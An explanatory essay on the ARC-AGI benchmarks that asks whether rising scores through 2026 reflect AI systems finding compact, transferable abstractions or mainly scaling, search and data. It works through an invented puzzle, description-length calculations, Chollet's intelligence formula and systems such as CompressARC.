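# Do rising ARC-AGI scores show that AI systems have found compact, transferable abstractions?

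## The ARC puzzles and how scores have risen

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC; the suffix, short for "artificial general intelligence", came later. Each puzzle shows a few worked examples of an unstated rule, which the solver has to infer and apply to a new case. People can usually do this without practice, but for about five years AI systems mostly could not. Between 2024 and December 2026, scores rose steeply on all three versions of the test, and the best systems now come close to full marks on the two newer ones.

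The reason for the rise in scores is disputed. One explanation is that AI systems have become able to find short, general rules and apply them to new problems. Another is that most of the gain came from more computing power, more practice material and many rounds of trial and correction. Deciding between them depends largely on what the puzzles require and what the scores measure.

### A sample puzzle

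The puzzles consist of coloured grids with up to 30 rows and 30 columns. Each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and a program receives as numbers. In the standard format described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the solver gets two or more demonstration pairs (typically three), each an input grid with its correct output. It then gets a test input and must construct the output from scratch, including the grid's height and width.

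Here is an invented puzzle, easier than most real ones. It has three demonstration pairs, all on black 10-by-10 grids. The first input contains a blue rectangle of twelve cells (three rows by four columns), a green square of four cells and an upright yellow line of three. In the output, the blue rectangle turns red and everything else stays the same. In the second pair, a yellow L-shape of seven cells, four wide and four tall, turns red, while two blue squares of four cells each stay blue. In the third, a green bar five cells wide and two tall turns red, while a yellow square of four cells and a single blue cell stay the same. The rule is "paint the largest object red".

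The first pair fits a rule that blue objects turn red, but the two blue squares in the second pair rule it out. The test input contains a grey square of nine cells, a horizontal blue line of six and a yellow square of four. Under the intended rule, the grey square turns red because it is the largest object. But the largest object in every demonstration was also the widest, so "paint the widest object red" fits all three pairs equally well, and that rule would paint the blue line.

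An answer counts only if every cell is right, so a grid with 99 correct cells out of 100 gets no credit. The solver may submit two answers for each test input (Chollet's original rules allowed three), so a solver unsure whether the rule is "largest" or "widest" could submit a grid for each and get the point if either is right. On the first two versions of the test, the score is the share of puzzles solved.

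### What Chollet wanted to measure

Chollet's complaint in 2019 was that AI research measured skill, and that developers can buy skill. With enough built-in knowledge of a game, or enough practice games, a program will play well without being able to learn anything else. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills that it does not yet have. In his formal definition each task contributes, roughly,

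skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

and a system's intelligence is the average of this over some range of tasks. Prior knowledge means the information relevant to the task that the system holds at the start. Experience means the relevant new information that it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is high when the simplest program that fits everything seen so far would fail on what comes next.

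Chollet's formula does not include computing power. He discussed adding it, along with time and energy, but chose to focus on information. A system that tries a million candidate rules before finding "largest object" therefore scores no lower than one that finds the rule at once, provided it needed no more information. Disqualifying a system for heavy computation applies a stricter standard than Chollet's.

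The ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved, so it does not measure efficiency directly. Chollet instead tried to design the puzzles to keep the denominator of the efficiency fraction small. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, the puzzles used for final scoring stay hidden, and all the puzzles draw on a limited stock of knowledge.

That stock is what psychologists call core knowledge, a set of notions that Elizabeth Spelke and others theorize all people share from early childhood. Chollet's puzzles may require four kinds: knowing that objects hold together, persist when hidden and affect each other by contact; knowing that some things act towards goals; counting and comparing small numbers; and elementary geometry, such as symmetry or the difference between inside and outside. The puzzles require no language, no facts about the world and no learned symbols such as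 arrows. To solve the red-object puzzle, for example, a solver needs to recognize objects and compare their sizes.

The assumption matters because the comparison with people is fair only if both sides start with about the same knowledge. Chollet said explicitly that systems with more extensive prior knowledge should not take such a test. Taken literally, this rule would exclude today's frontier models (the most capable general models of their time) because they have been trained on a vast amount of human writing, but they are now the best-known systems tested on it.

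### Hidden puzzles and two rankings

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, runs the tests and publishes under the name ARC Prize. It sorts the puzzles by how secret they are. Anyone can download the public ones and train a system on them. The semi-private puzzles, 120 of them in ARC-AGI-2, are unpublished, but the Foundation has to send them to companies' servers to test those companies' models, so some may leak. The Foundation doesn't send another 120 private puzzles to any outside service, and it uses them to determine the final competition results.

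In an analysis by the AI firm Poetiq, described in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, many language models did significantly worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones, probably because public puzzles end up in training data. For the newest version, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, though part of that gap could come from the public games being easier. A score on public puzzles, including the 99% in that paper's title, is weak evidence of how well a system would do on new problems.

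The Foundation ranks systems in two places. Its open leaderboard includes frontier models that the Foundation can reach only through a company's service, and the scores come mainly from the semi-private set. The other ranking is an annual competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, where entries must run without internet access and so can't query a company's model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) lists the 2026 limits on hardware and running time as four L4 graphics processors for twelve hours on ARC-AGI-2 and one RTX PRO 6000 for nine hours on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the Kaggle budget is $50 for 120 puzzles, while the systems it lists have a ceiling of $10,000.

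These limits apply only to the run itself. A team may upload a neural network that has already been trained with any amount of computation. Frieder's entry uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that determine what a network does), compressed to fit the permitted hardware. A Kaggle score is therefore achieved with limited computation during the run, but not necessarily with little computation overall.

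While a Kaggle contest is open, its "public leaderboard" shows scores on the semi-private puzzles, despite the name. Frieder's 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 is one of these scores. Scores on the private puzzles determine the prizes after entries close.

### The second and third versions

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and kept the grid format, but its puzzles require longer reasoning. The solver may have to combine several rules, apply rules in order, or work out from the examples what symbols mean. A harder version of the red-object puzzle might put a small key in one corner that assigns a colour to each number of holes. The solver would have to find the largest object, count its holes, look up the colour and then paint. The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second.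 Still, at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, according to Chollet and colleagues.

The third version, launched in March 2026, uses small turn-based games instead of grids with answers. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers also screened the games for novelty. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. A player who has mastered one game should therefore find little to reuse in the next.

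Scoring changed as well. On ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation compares the number of moves a system makes on each level with a human baseline, so a percentage is no longer the share of problems solved. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, the baseline is the median number of moves among people who finished the level, drawn from tests with about 500 members of the public. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game in no more moves than the baseline. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. The third version thus brings experience, one part of Chollet's fraction, into the score but still leaves out computation.

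### From 20% to over 90%

The first ARC competition, held on Kaggle in 2020, ended with a best score of about 20%. The winning program searched by brute force through combinations of small hand-written operations, such as "find the largest object" or "change colour", and kept any combination that reproduced the demonstration outputs. Solvers of this type dominated the field for the next three years.

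Language models were meanwhile improving at many other tasks through pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a network adjusts its weights to predict a large body of text. But more pretraining did little to raise their ARC scores. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that even in March 2026, the newest models performed poorly on the 2019 puzzles when they had to answer without further adaptation or reasoning.

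Scores had stalled until 2024, when two techniques raised them. In test-time training, a network adjusts its weights on each puzzle's demonstration pairs before answering. Reasoning models, which OpenAI's o1 and o3 made prominent, produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, so they can try a rule such as "blue things turn red", find that the second pair contradicts it, and try another. During the 2024 contest, the best Kaggle score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). The Foundation's later paper attributes a score of 53.5% on the private set to test-time training. Systems on the open leaderboard were allowed about a thousand times as much computing power but scored about the same until 20 December 2024, when ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" for o3.

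In 2025 a team from the chip company NVIDIA won on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with test-time training and many synthetic puzzles, which are generated for practice. The best open result that autumn came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro inside a harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated attempts. The 2026 results came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the threshold for a grand prize that had gone unclaimed in both earlier years. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, a score also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

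The table lists the best results by date. An empty cell means the row records a result from the other ranking. Since September 2026, the open leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 has given separate figures for "standard" runs, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes, and "adapter" runs, in which it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

| Date | Version | Open leaderboard | Kaggle competition | Reported by |
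|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | | about 20% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | close to the Kaggle score until o3 | 55.5% | ARC Prize |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% (Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness) | 24.03% | Chollet and colleagues |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.51% | | Zeng and colleagues |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.78% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | | Zeng and colleagues |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapter (GPT-6 Astra) | | ARC Prize |
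| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | | 91.25% | Faisal |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 81.2% standard (Claude Fable 5.2), 100% adapter (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 72.56% | Faisal |

The table's rows do not show one continuous trend. The score fell from 55.5% in 2024 to 24.03% in 2025 because the puzzles got harder, not because the systems got weaker, and the Foundation plans to change the puzzles again with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Scores within a row also need careful comparison, because the two rankings use different hidden puzzles. Within one version and one ranking, scores have clearly risen, from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year on ARC-AGI-2 under Kaggle's limits, and from 0.51% to 62.7% in under six months for frontier models on ARC-AGI-3.

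Larger models do not always score higher. Faisal also mentions a 76-million-parameter network, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the running ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026. The NVIDIA team had won the year before with a 4-billion-parameter model that scored nearly twelve points lower, though on the private puzzles.

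## The argument that scale and not abstraction produced the gains

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case that progress on ARC owed more to scaling up computing power than to discovering abstractions. It surveys 82 ARC systems, with results up to February 2026. An abstraction is a representation that keeps what matters for a class of problems and drops the rest. "Largest object" is one, because it keeps size and drops colour, shape and position.

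Their argument rests on five premises:

1. Scores rise with spending. By their estimate, each tenfold increase in cost per puzzle adds about 15 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1.
2. The best small systems needed vast numbers of made-up puzzles. The NVIDIA team that won in 2025 with 24% used 266,000 of them.
3. The strongest systems depend on refinement loops, in which a system proposes an answer or a program, checks it and revises it.
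4. Every kind of system does worse on the next version. Scores typically fell by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.
5. People solve the puzzles with far less energy and money. The survey's estimate for a person is about 2,400 joules per puzzle, and for AI systems at least a million times as much.

Vahdati and colleagues infer from these premises that scaling and refinement drove most of the progress, "rather than... discovering compact, transferable abstractions". An abstraction is compact if its description is short compared with the data it accounts for, and transferable if it improves performance on problems that differ from those on which a system learned it.

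Each premise describes something unexpected in a solver that had grasped the rule. Someone who knows to paint the largest object red needed only three demonstration pairs to learn that, and gains nothing from a thousand further attempts. Someone who can find the largest object and can count holes should also be able to solve a puzzle that requires both. People solve most of these puzzles within minutes, so a method that takes little computation must exist.

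Vahdati and colleagues state their conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. In the passage quoted above, they say that scaling "largely" explains the progress, and they grant that the best systems approximate parts of abstraction discovery. Program-writing systems, for example, look for reusable operations. In their closing chapter, they go further and write that no current system discovers abstractions spontaneously, as people do. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since one clear counterexample would refute the stronger one.

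Some of the scores behind the argument are out of date. The best private Kaggle result on ARC-AGI-2 has since passed 90%. That casts doubt on the fourth premise in particular, but a high score doesn't refute the conclusion, which is about how systems reach their scores. Vahdati and colleagues would learn more from a system that scored 60% by finding reusable building blocks than from one that scored 80% by memorizing.

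### "More with less"

Vahdati and colleagues took their central contrast from complexity science. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) asked whether language models have "emergent" abilities in the physicists' sense. In AI, the word usually means that an ability appears suddenly as models grow. They cite an example in which a model with 13 billion parameters got 8% of three-digit additions right and one with 175 billion got 80%. Krakauer and colleagues consider such a jump neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They ask whether a new, shorter description of the system has become possible that ignores the small parts and still predicts what happens, which physicists call an effective theory.

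The survey's illustration is the ideal gas law. A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, and a full account would list the position and velocity of each. The law gives the pressure from three quantities:

pressure = amount of gas × constant × temperature ÷ volume.

If the absolute temperature in a sealed bottle doubles, the pressure doubles too, wherever the individual molecules are. The rule "Paint the largest object red" works similarly in the invented puzzle. It determines which cells change, and anyone solving the puzzle with this rule can ignore the original colours.

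Krakauer and colleagues make the same point with fluid dynamics, then use the inverse square law to show how a good abstraction can be useful outside its original field. The law describes how gravity weakens with distance, but physicists also found it in electrostatics and acoustics. This reuse by analogy is what they mean by intelligence, which they contrast with capability. A pocket calculator is very capable because its engineers gave it efficient methods for many kinds of arithmetic, but it can't relate one method to another or adapt one to a new purpose.

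On this view, a mathematician does "more with less", explaining a growing number of phenomena with a few basic ideas. A system that does "more with more" also explains more and more phenomena, but needs a growing number of separate ideas to do so. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that language models do "more with more". They call emergent intelligence unproven in these models, which is more cautious than saying the models lack it.

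The phrase changed its meaning somewhat when it entered the ARC debate. The original contrast was about accumulating ideas, but the survey applies it to accumulating samples, computing power, data and ensembles of models. Krakauer and colleagues also care about energy, and describe human intelligence as solving problems quickly and with little effort. But the number of ideas and the amount of energy are different quantities. A supercomputer may spend a month solving the few equations of fluid dynamics, while a phone can look up a million unrelated facts on a single battery charge.

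All five premises also concern outward matters such as scores, prices and quantities of data. Krakauer and colleagues hold that nobody can establish emergence in a trained network from its outward behaviour alone, because training may have programmed the behaviour in. They say researchers have to look inside the network for variables that are fewer than the details they replace and can be used for prediction in their place. If they are right, outward behaviour is at best indirect evidence that a network contains no abstraction.

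### The unstated premise

The argument needs a further premise to get from prices and scores to a conclusion about abstractions, namely that a system with the right abstraction would be cheap to run, need little data and keep its score on harder puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues state roughly the first of these three claims, writing that discovering compressed representations "inherently requires less computational work" than exhaustive search or memorization. With the full premise, the argument is valid, because current systems are expensive and need a lot of data, and so can't hold the right abstractions. Without it, the five premises could all be true and the conclusion false.

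Suppose a woman spends three weeks on the harder version of the red-object puzzle, the one with the colour key in the corner. After trying many rules about width, position and symmetry, she writes down one that works: find the largest object, count its holes and paint it the colour that the key gives for that number. She is a terrible solver by cost per puzzle, but her rule is short and correct, and she can apply it to a new grid in seconds. If she reads it to a friend, the friend gets the same rule with almost no effort.

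So a compact rule can take a long search to find. Krakauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. After long trial and error, both developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that let them infer which set applied. People who were given a verbal explanation could form the same pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues take the experiment to demonstrate the power of understanding, but it is also an example of slow search and quick instruction leading to the same representation.

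A defender of the argument could answer that the three weeks are still some evidence against abstraction, because a person with a better sense of what tends to matter in these puzzles would have thought of counting holes on the first afternoon. If the woman also needs three weeks for each of the next few puzzles, she probably lacks the general notions that would narrow her search. This seems right, but it means the test is how her solving time changes over many puzzles rather than how long she takes on one.

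ARC results rarely include the cost of applying a rule once it has been found. A solver applies each rule to only one or two test inputs before moving on, so the published cost per puzzle is almost entirely the cost of finding the rule. Any saving from reuse would have to appear as a shorter search on later puzzles.

Vahdati and colleagues describe one system that made such a saving. Eric Pang's 2025 entry writes candidate solutions in Python and stores useful pieces in a library. It collected 538 programs from 1,000 training puzzles, and the number of calls to a language model fell from 36 per puzzle to 10. This is modest transfer, since work on earlier puzzles reduced the calls needed for later ones. Yet the system's score dropped from 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 to 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

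Other systems combine the expected signs of abstraction differently. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, searches directly for a short description of each puzzle. The network has only 76,000 parameters and gets no training before it is given the puzzle, according to ARC Prize's December review of that year's contest (ARC Prize, 2025). It therefore needs almost no data, but it takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card, and it solved 20% of one ARC-AGI-1 set and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons at great length, shows nearly the reverse pattern. In the survey's figures, it kept most of its score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, falling from 96.0% to 84.6%, while its cost rose from about $7 to about $14 per puzzle. Google has not disclosed what data it trained on.

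Low cost, small data and a stable score evidently don't always occur together, so the unstated premise is too strong. It could be narrowed to say that the *right* abstraction would bring all three and that none of these systems has it, but then we would need an independent way to recognize the right abstraction. Otherwise, no system could count as evidence against the premise.

A system's score might fall from the first version to the second even if it has every abstraction the puzzles require, because it might fail to combine them. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the second version in March of that year, it reported that reasoning systems could consistently find and apply the rules in puzzles that had only one or very few. They struggled when several rules interacted, or when the context determined how a rule applied. The fall in scores was evidence of a weakness, but it doesn't show whether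 the systems failed to find the rules or failed to combine them. People also take about ten times as long on the second version as on the first, and this isn't taken as evidence that they understand objects and symmetry any less.

### Who makes the discovery

"Discovering" in the survey's conclusion can refer to researchers discovering methods, such as test-time training, or to systems discovering the rules of particular puzzles. Evidence that one has happened is often poor evidence that the other has.

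Researchers' discoveries contributed to the gains. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* notes that scores on the first version rose little, even as basic language models grew 50,000-fold in scale, until methods that adapt to each puzzle arrived in late 2024. If computing power alone had been enough, scores should have risen years earlier. ARC Prize (2024) had set up its million-dollar contest to find out whether artificial general intelligence would require new ideas, and it counted test-time training and using language models to guide a search for programs among the ideas the contest produced.

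Vahdati and colleagues agree that methods mattered. Early in the survey, they say that "algorithmic innovation", with refinement loops as a leading example, improved efficiency far more than extra computing power did. In their conclusion, they group refinement with scaling and contrast both with abstraction. The two passages are compatible if the first is about researchers and the second is about systems. Researchers invented a better way to search, but the systems that use it may or may not end up with compact rules. A reader who misses this change of subject could think the survey contradicts itself about whether new ideas drove the progress.

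The same shift affects a remark that the survey takes from ARC Prize's December 2025 review. ARC Prize judged that engineering was now the main obstacle to higher accuracy on the first two versions, while "science and ideas" still limited efficiency. The jump in Kaggle scores during 2026 is consistent with accuracy being mainly an engineering problem. But the remark is about ideas that researchers still lack, which is a separate matter from whether current systems, inefficient as they are, find a puzzle's rule before they answer it.

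A system can also contain an abstraction that it did not discover. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, imagines an engineer who studies an item on an IQ test, works out the solution and writes it as a program. The program gets the item right, but Chollet credits all the intelligence to the engineer and no more to the program than to the paper on which someone writes a proof. The program that won the 2020 ARC contest was partly such a case, because its author supplied the reusable operations and the program found only the combinations.

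### Scale as a means of finding short rules

The scaling account attributes the rising scores mainly to more computing power, data and search, while the abstraction account attributes them largely to systems finding short, reusable rules. These accounts answer slightly different questions, although the survey treats them as rivals. The first is about the resources used to produce the gains, and the second is about what the systems learned. Both could be true, because greater scale could be what allowed the systems to find such rules.

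Krakauer and colleagues list scaling first among the conditions under which emergence may occur. When a system gains more components, its internal organization can change so that a simpler description becomes possible. The gas law, for example, works because a trillion trillion molecules in a box produce a steady pressure, which three molecules would not. Something comparable might happen in a neural network. They cite a study in which a language model's errors fell sharply just as it acquired an internal representation of syntax, and they consider this a candidate for emergence through scaling.

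Krakauer and colleagues also discuss OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of legal moves alone. Researchers then found a representation of the board inside it. This looks like a compact model learned from a large amount of data, though later work described its knowledge as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules of thumb. They regard the evidence as incomplete. The disagreement is at least about the right question, which is whether training produced one compact model or many partial rules.

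*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the case for scale. Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning from trial and reward, looked back over 70 years of AI research and saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping. Breakthroughs came from general methods, such as search and learning, that could use more computation as it got cheaper.

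Sutton advised researchers to stop building in simple notions of "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". The list closely resembles the core knowledge on which Chollet based his puzzles later the same year. Sutton did not object to machines arriving at these notions themselves, only to researchers supplying them. He wanted "AI agents that can discover like we can", and thought that large amounts of computation would produce them. In that respect, he hoped for what the abstraction account describes.

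Sutton differs from Krakauer and colleagues on how compact the results will be. He thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex because the world is, and he expects machines to find good approximations to that complexity. He may be right about vision or speech. The ARC puzzles are a special case because a person designed each one around a rule that other people can work out from a few examples. A fairly short rule therefore exists whether or not a given solver finds it.

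Chollet's 2019 paper can be read as a reply to Sutton, although it addresses AI research in general. Both men discuss IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Sutton sees the match as an early victory for search over human insight, while Chollet sees it as a warning, because neither the program nor what its builders had learned was useful beyond similar board games.

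Chollet illustrates the danger of unlimited data with an imaginary program that is little more than a lookup table. It stores every situation it has seen with the right response, and in a new situation it uses the response stored for the most similar one. With enough examples this program could master any video game, but its ability to generalize would never improve, because more data only narrows the gaps between stored cases. A high score would not distinguish it from a system that had found the rules of the game.

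The lookup table is a good objection to skill that developers get by adding data, but a weaker one to search, which Chollet's formula does not penalize. A program that tries rules until one fits, and then gets an unseen test grid right, has not looked up a stored answer. ARC Prize objected to search more explicitly in its March 2025 announcement. It conceded that brute force could eventually solve ARC, given unlimited resources, but denied that this would be true intelligence. "Intelligence is about finding the solution efficiently, not exhaustively", ARC Prize wrote, and from then on it published costs alongside scores.

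That is a reasonable way to define intelligence, and by that definition the expense of current systems counts against them. But we can't use it to determine what their searches find. By the same standard, the woman with the two notebooks showed little intelligence in those three weeks, even though she found the rule.

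## What makes an abstraction compact

The rule the woman found after three weeks was short in the everyday sense, since she could read it to a friend in one sentence. Information theory has a stricter measure called description length, which is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to state whatever the rule leaves unexplained. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing among 64 such options takes six bits.

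The minimum description length principle says to prefer the rule with the smallest total. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) applied the principle to ARC, and *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) writes the total as a two-part code:

L(rule, data) = L(rule) + L(data given rule).

For a grid puzzle, the second part lists the cells that the rule gets wrong.

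### Counting bits in the red-object puzzle

The three demonstration outputs in the invented puzzle have 300 cells in all. Specifying one of ten colours takes about 3.32 bits, so listing every cell takes about 997 bits.

Now suppose the solver can write rules in a vocabulary of 64 symbols, at six bits per symbol. "Paint the largest object red" takes five symbols (*recolour*, *greatest*, *area*, *objects*, *red*), or 30 bits, if everything the rule doesn't mention stays unchanged. The rule gets every cell right, so the second part of the code takes zero bits.

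Rules that are partly right fall in between. Correcting one cell takes about ten bits, made up of 6.6 to identify which of the 100 cells is wrong and 3.3 to give its colour. The table leaves out the few bits needed to specify how many corrections follow.

| Description of the three outputs | Bits for the rule | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every cell | 0 | 997 | 997 |
| Copy the input | 6 | 289 (29 cells) | 295 |
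| Paint blue objects red | 24 | 259 (26 cells) | 283 |
| Paint the largest object red | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Paint the widest object red | 30 | 0 | 30 |

"Copy the input" is the shortest rule in the table, but it leaves 29 cells to correct. "Paint blue objects red" gets the first pair entirely right but fails on the other two, so it saves only 12 bits over copying. A solver that minimizes the total will drop both rules once it finds the one about the largest object.

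Compactness can rule out many bad explanations, but it can't distinguish the intended rule here, "paint the object with the largest area red", from "paint the widest object red". The wrong rule only replaces *area* with *width*, so the two are equally long.

Another demonstration could break the tie. If the solver also saw the correct answer to the test input, the "widest" rule would leave 15 cells to correct, making its total code about 150 bits longer than the right rule's. Prior knowledge could also break the tie. Code lengths come from probabilities, by the formula L(x) = −log P(x), so common symbols get short codes. If *area* made up an eighth of all the symbols in past rules and *width* only one in 128, *area* would take three bits and *width* seven. The right rule's code would then be four bits shorter, which amounts to treating that rule as 16 times more probable. That preference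 would come from knowing what puzzle designers tend to do, not from anything in the three demonstrations.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Chollet's formula

These totals depend on the vocabulary. A solver without the symbol *objects* would have to spell out "touching cells that share a colour", which would make its rule much longer. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data on a fixed general-purpose computer, reduces this dependence. Any such computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the computer changes the length by no more than a constant.

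The choice of programming language can change the length of the shortest program by up to a fixed constant. This constant hardly matters for a long file, but it may well be larger than a 30-bit rule. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so no procedure can find the shortest program for every piece of data. Practical systems therefore use a restricted language or an approximation that someone has to choose.

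Chollet built his 2019 definition of intelligence out of these shortest-program lengths. The fraction in the first section was a simplified version. The full formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × Σ (probability of curriculum × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))].

Value is how much the evaluator cares about a task, which Chollet admits is subjective. Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving the task. A curriculum is a possible sequence of situations and feedback from which the system learns. The sum (Σ) includes only the curricula after which the system reaches the required skill, so a system that often fails gets a lower total.

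The other three terms are shares of the shortest program that solves the task. Take that to be the 30-bit rule.

- **Priors** are the share that the system's starting state already supplies. If knowing about objects and sizes leaves only 12 bits to find, priors are 18 ÷ 30, or 0.6.
- **Experience** is the share that the training data supplies. If the demonstrations provide the remaining 12 bits, experience is 0.4.
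- **Generalization difficulty** is the share that is still missing when one already has the system's starting state and the shortest program that fits the training data. If that program is the "largest" rule, the difficulty is zero. If it is the "widest" rule, someone has to say which of the five symbols to replace and with what. That takes about 8 bits, so the difficulty is at most about 0.28.

Chollet's formula does not reward compactness in itself. He writes that a system that always produces the simplest program consistent with its data can do well only on tasks with zero generalization difficulty. His example uses labelled points on a line. The point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true", so the shortest rule is "true above zero". A new point at −0.1 is also "true", which the shortest rule gets wrong. A program that stores both old points and copies the label of the nearer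 one gets it right, but preparing for new cases in this way makes the program longer.

The shortest rule that fits the puzzles seen so far may leave out what the next puzzle requires. This complicates the argument of Vahdati and colleagues, who treat compactness and transfer as going together.

### Four meanings of "compact"

When people call an ARC system compact, they may mean that it has few parameters, writes short solution programs, learned from little data or costs little per answer. A system can be compact in one of these ways and large or expensive in another. Only the length of the solution program corresponds directly to the 30 bits in the example.

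Frieder's entry has 176 billion parameters, but it solves ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by writing and testing programs that transform the grids. Anyone can therefore measure the length of its solutions, regardless of the model's size. According to Chollet and colleagues, NVIDIA's winning 2025 system cost only $0.20 per puzzle, but its developers had first trained it on 266,000 synthetic puzzles.

A model with a fixed number of parameters can use very different amounts of computation when it runs. *arc tiny transformer models* lists a 50-million-parameter network that solves 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it gives a single direct answer. With test-time training and 128 candidate answers from altered versions of each puzzle, the same network reaches 47.75%.

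Even the parameter count can mislead. The Tiny Recursive Model is known for scoring 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters. Vakde (2026), in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, objects that the 7 million leaves out more than 100 million learned embedding weights, which make the model more like a lookup table.

The length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to the length of a rule. Chollet and colleagues suggest reading a model's chain of reasoning as a program in ordinary language. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, about 1,400 times as many. The puzzle's rule was the same for both models, so most of the extra text presumably went into exploring and checking.

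### Charging for the weights

A large model may state a puzzle's rule in a few symbols, but only because billions of weights give those symbols their meaning. A complete description of many puzzles would have to include the weights:

total = L(weights) + Σ over puzzles of [L(rule given weights) + L(data given rule and weights)].

A large model compresses nothing if we count all its weights toward ARC, but it would be odd to count them all, because the same weights also let the model write software and answer questions about history. At three bits per parameter, the precision that Frieder used for part of the model, 176 billion parameters come to about 530 billion bits. That is more than 4 billion bits for each of 120 puzzles, while listing three outputs of the largest size takes about 9,000 bits.

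Leaving the weights out of the count is worse. A model that had memorized the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 could specify any solution by its number in the list, which takes about nine bits, so memorizing would count as more compact than the 30-bit rule.

Chollet's formula counts only the information in a system that bears on the task. Knowledge of history adds almost nothing to the total, while a stored solution counts in full as prior knowledge. Nobody can compute this total exactly, but evaluators can apply the idea in practice. They can count general knowledge once, across everything the model does with it, and count whatever the system learns for a particular puzzle, including weights it adjusts during test-time training, toward that puzzle. They can also use hidden puzzles, so that the general knowledge is unlikely to contain the answers.

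An earlier essay by Vakde, *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)*, gives a further reason to count shared knowledge once. The puzzles draw on the same stock of ideas, such as symmetry and filling in gaps, so one joint description of all of them is shorter than separate descriptions of each. A solver that starts afresh on every puzzle has to describe symmetry again each time it comes up.

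### CompressARC: one network per puzzle

CompressARC starts afresh on each puzzle. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) began by imagining a contest to write the shortest program that prints all the ARC puzzles, allowing anything in place of the missing answers. Storing the grids would make the program far too long, so a short program would have to exploit the puzzles' rules. Liao and Gu hypothesized that such a program would then fill in the missing answers correctly.

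Searching through all possible programs would take impossibly long, so CompressARC adjusts a small neural network instead:

1. It takes one puzzle and lays out all the grids together, leaving the unknown answer blank. It creates a network of 76,000 parameters with random weights.
2. It draws a set of random numbers, called z. The network turns z into a probability for each colour in each cell of each grid, including the blank one.
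3. It computes a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The loss is the number of bits that z carries about the puzzle plus the number of bits it takes to correct the network's predictions of the known grids.
4. It changes the weights, and the distribution from which it draws z, so as to lower the loss. It repeats this 2,000 times.
5. It submits the two answers that came up most often along the way, after discounting early and uncertain ones.

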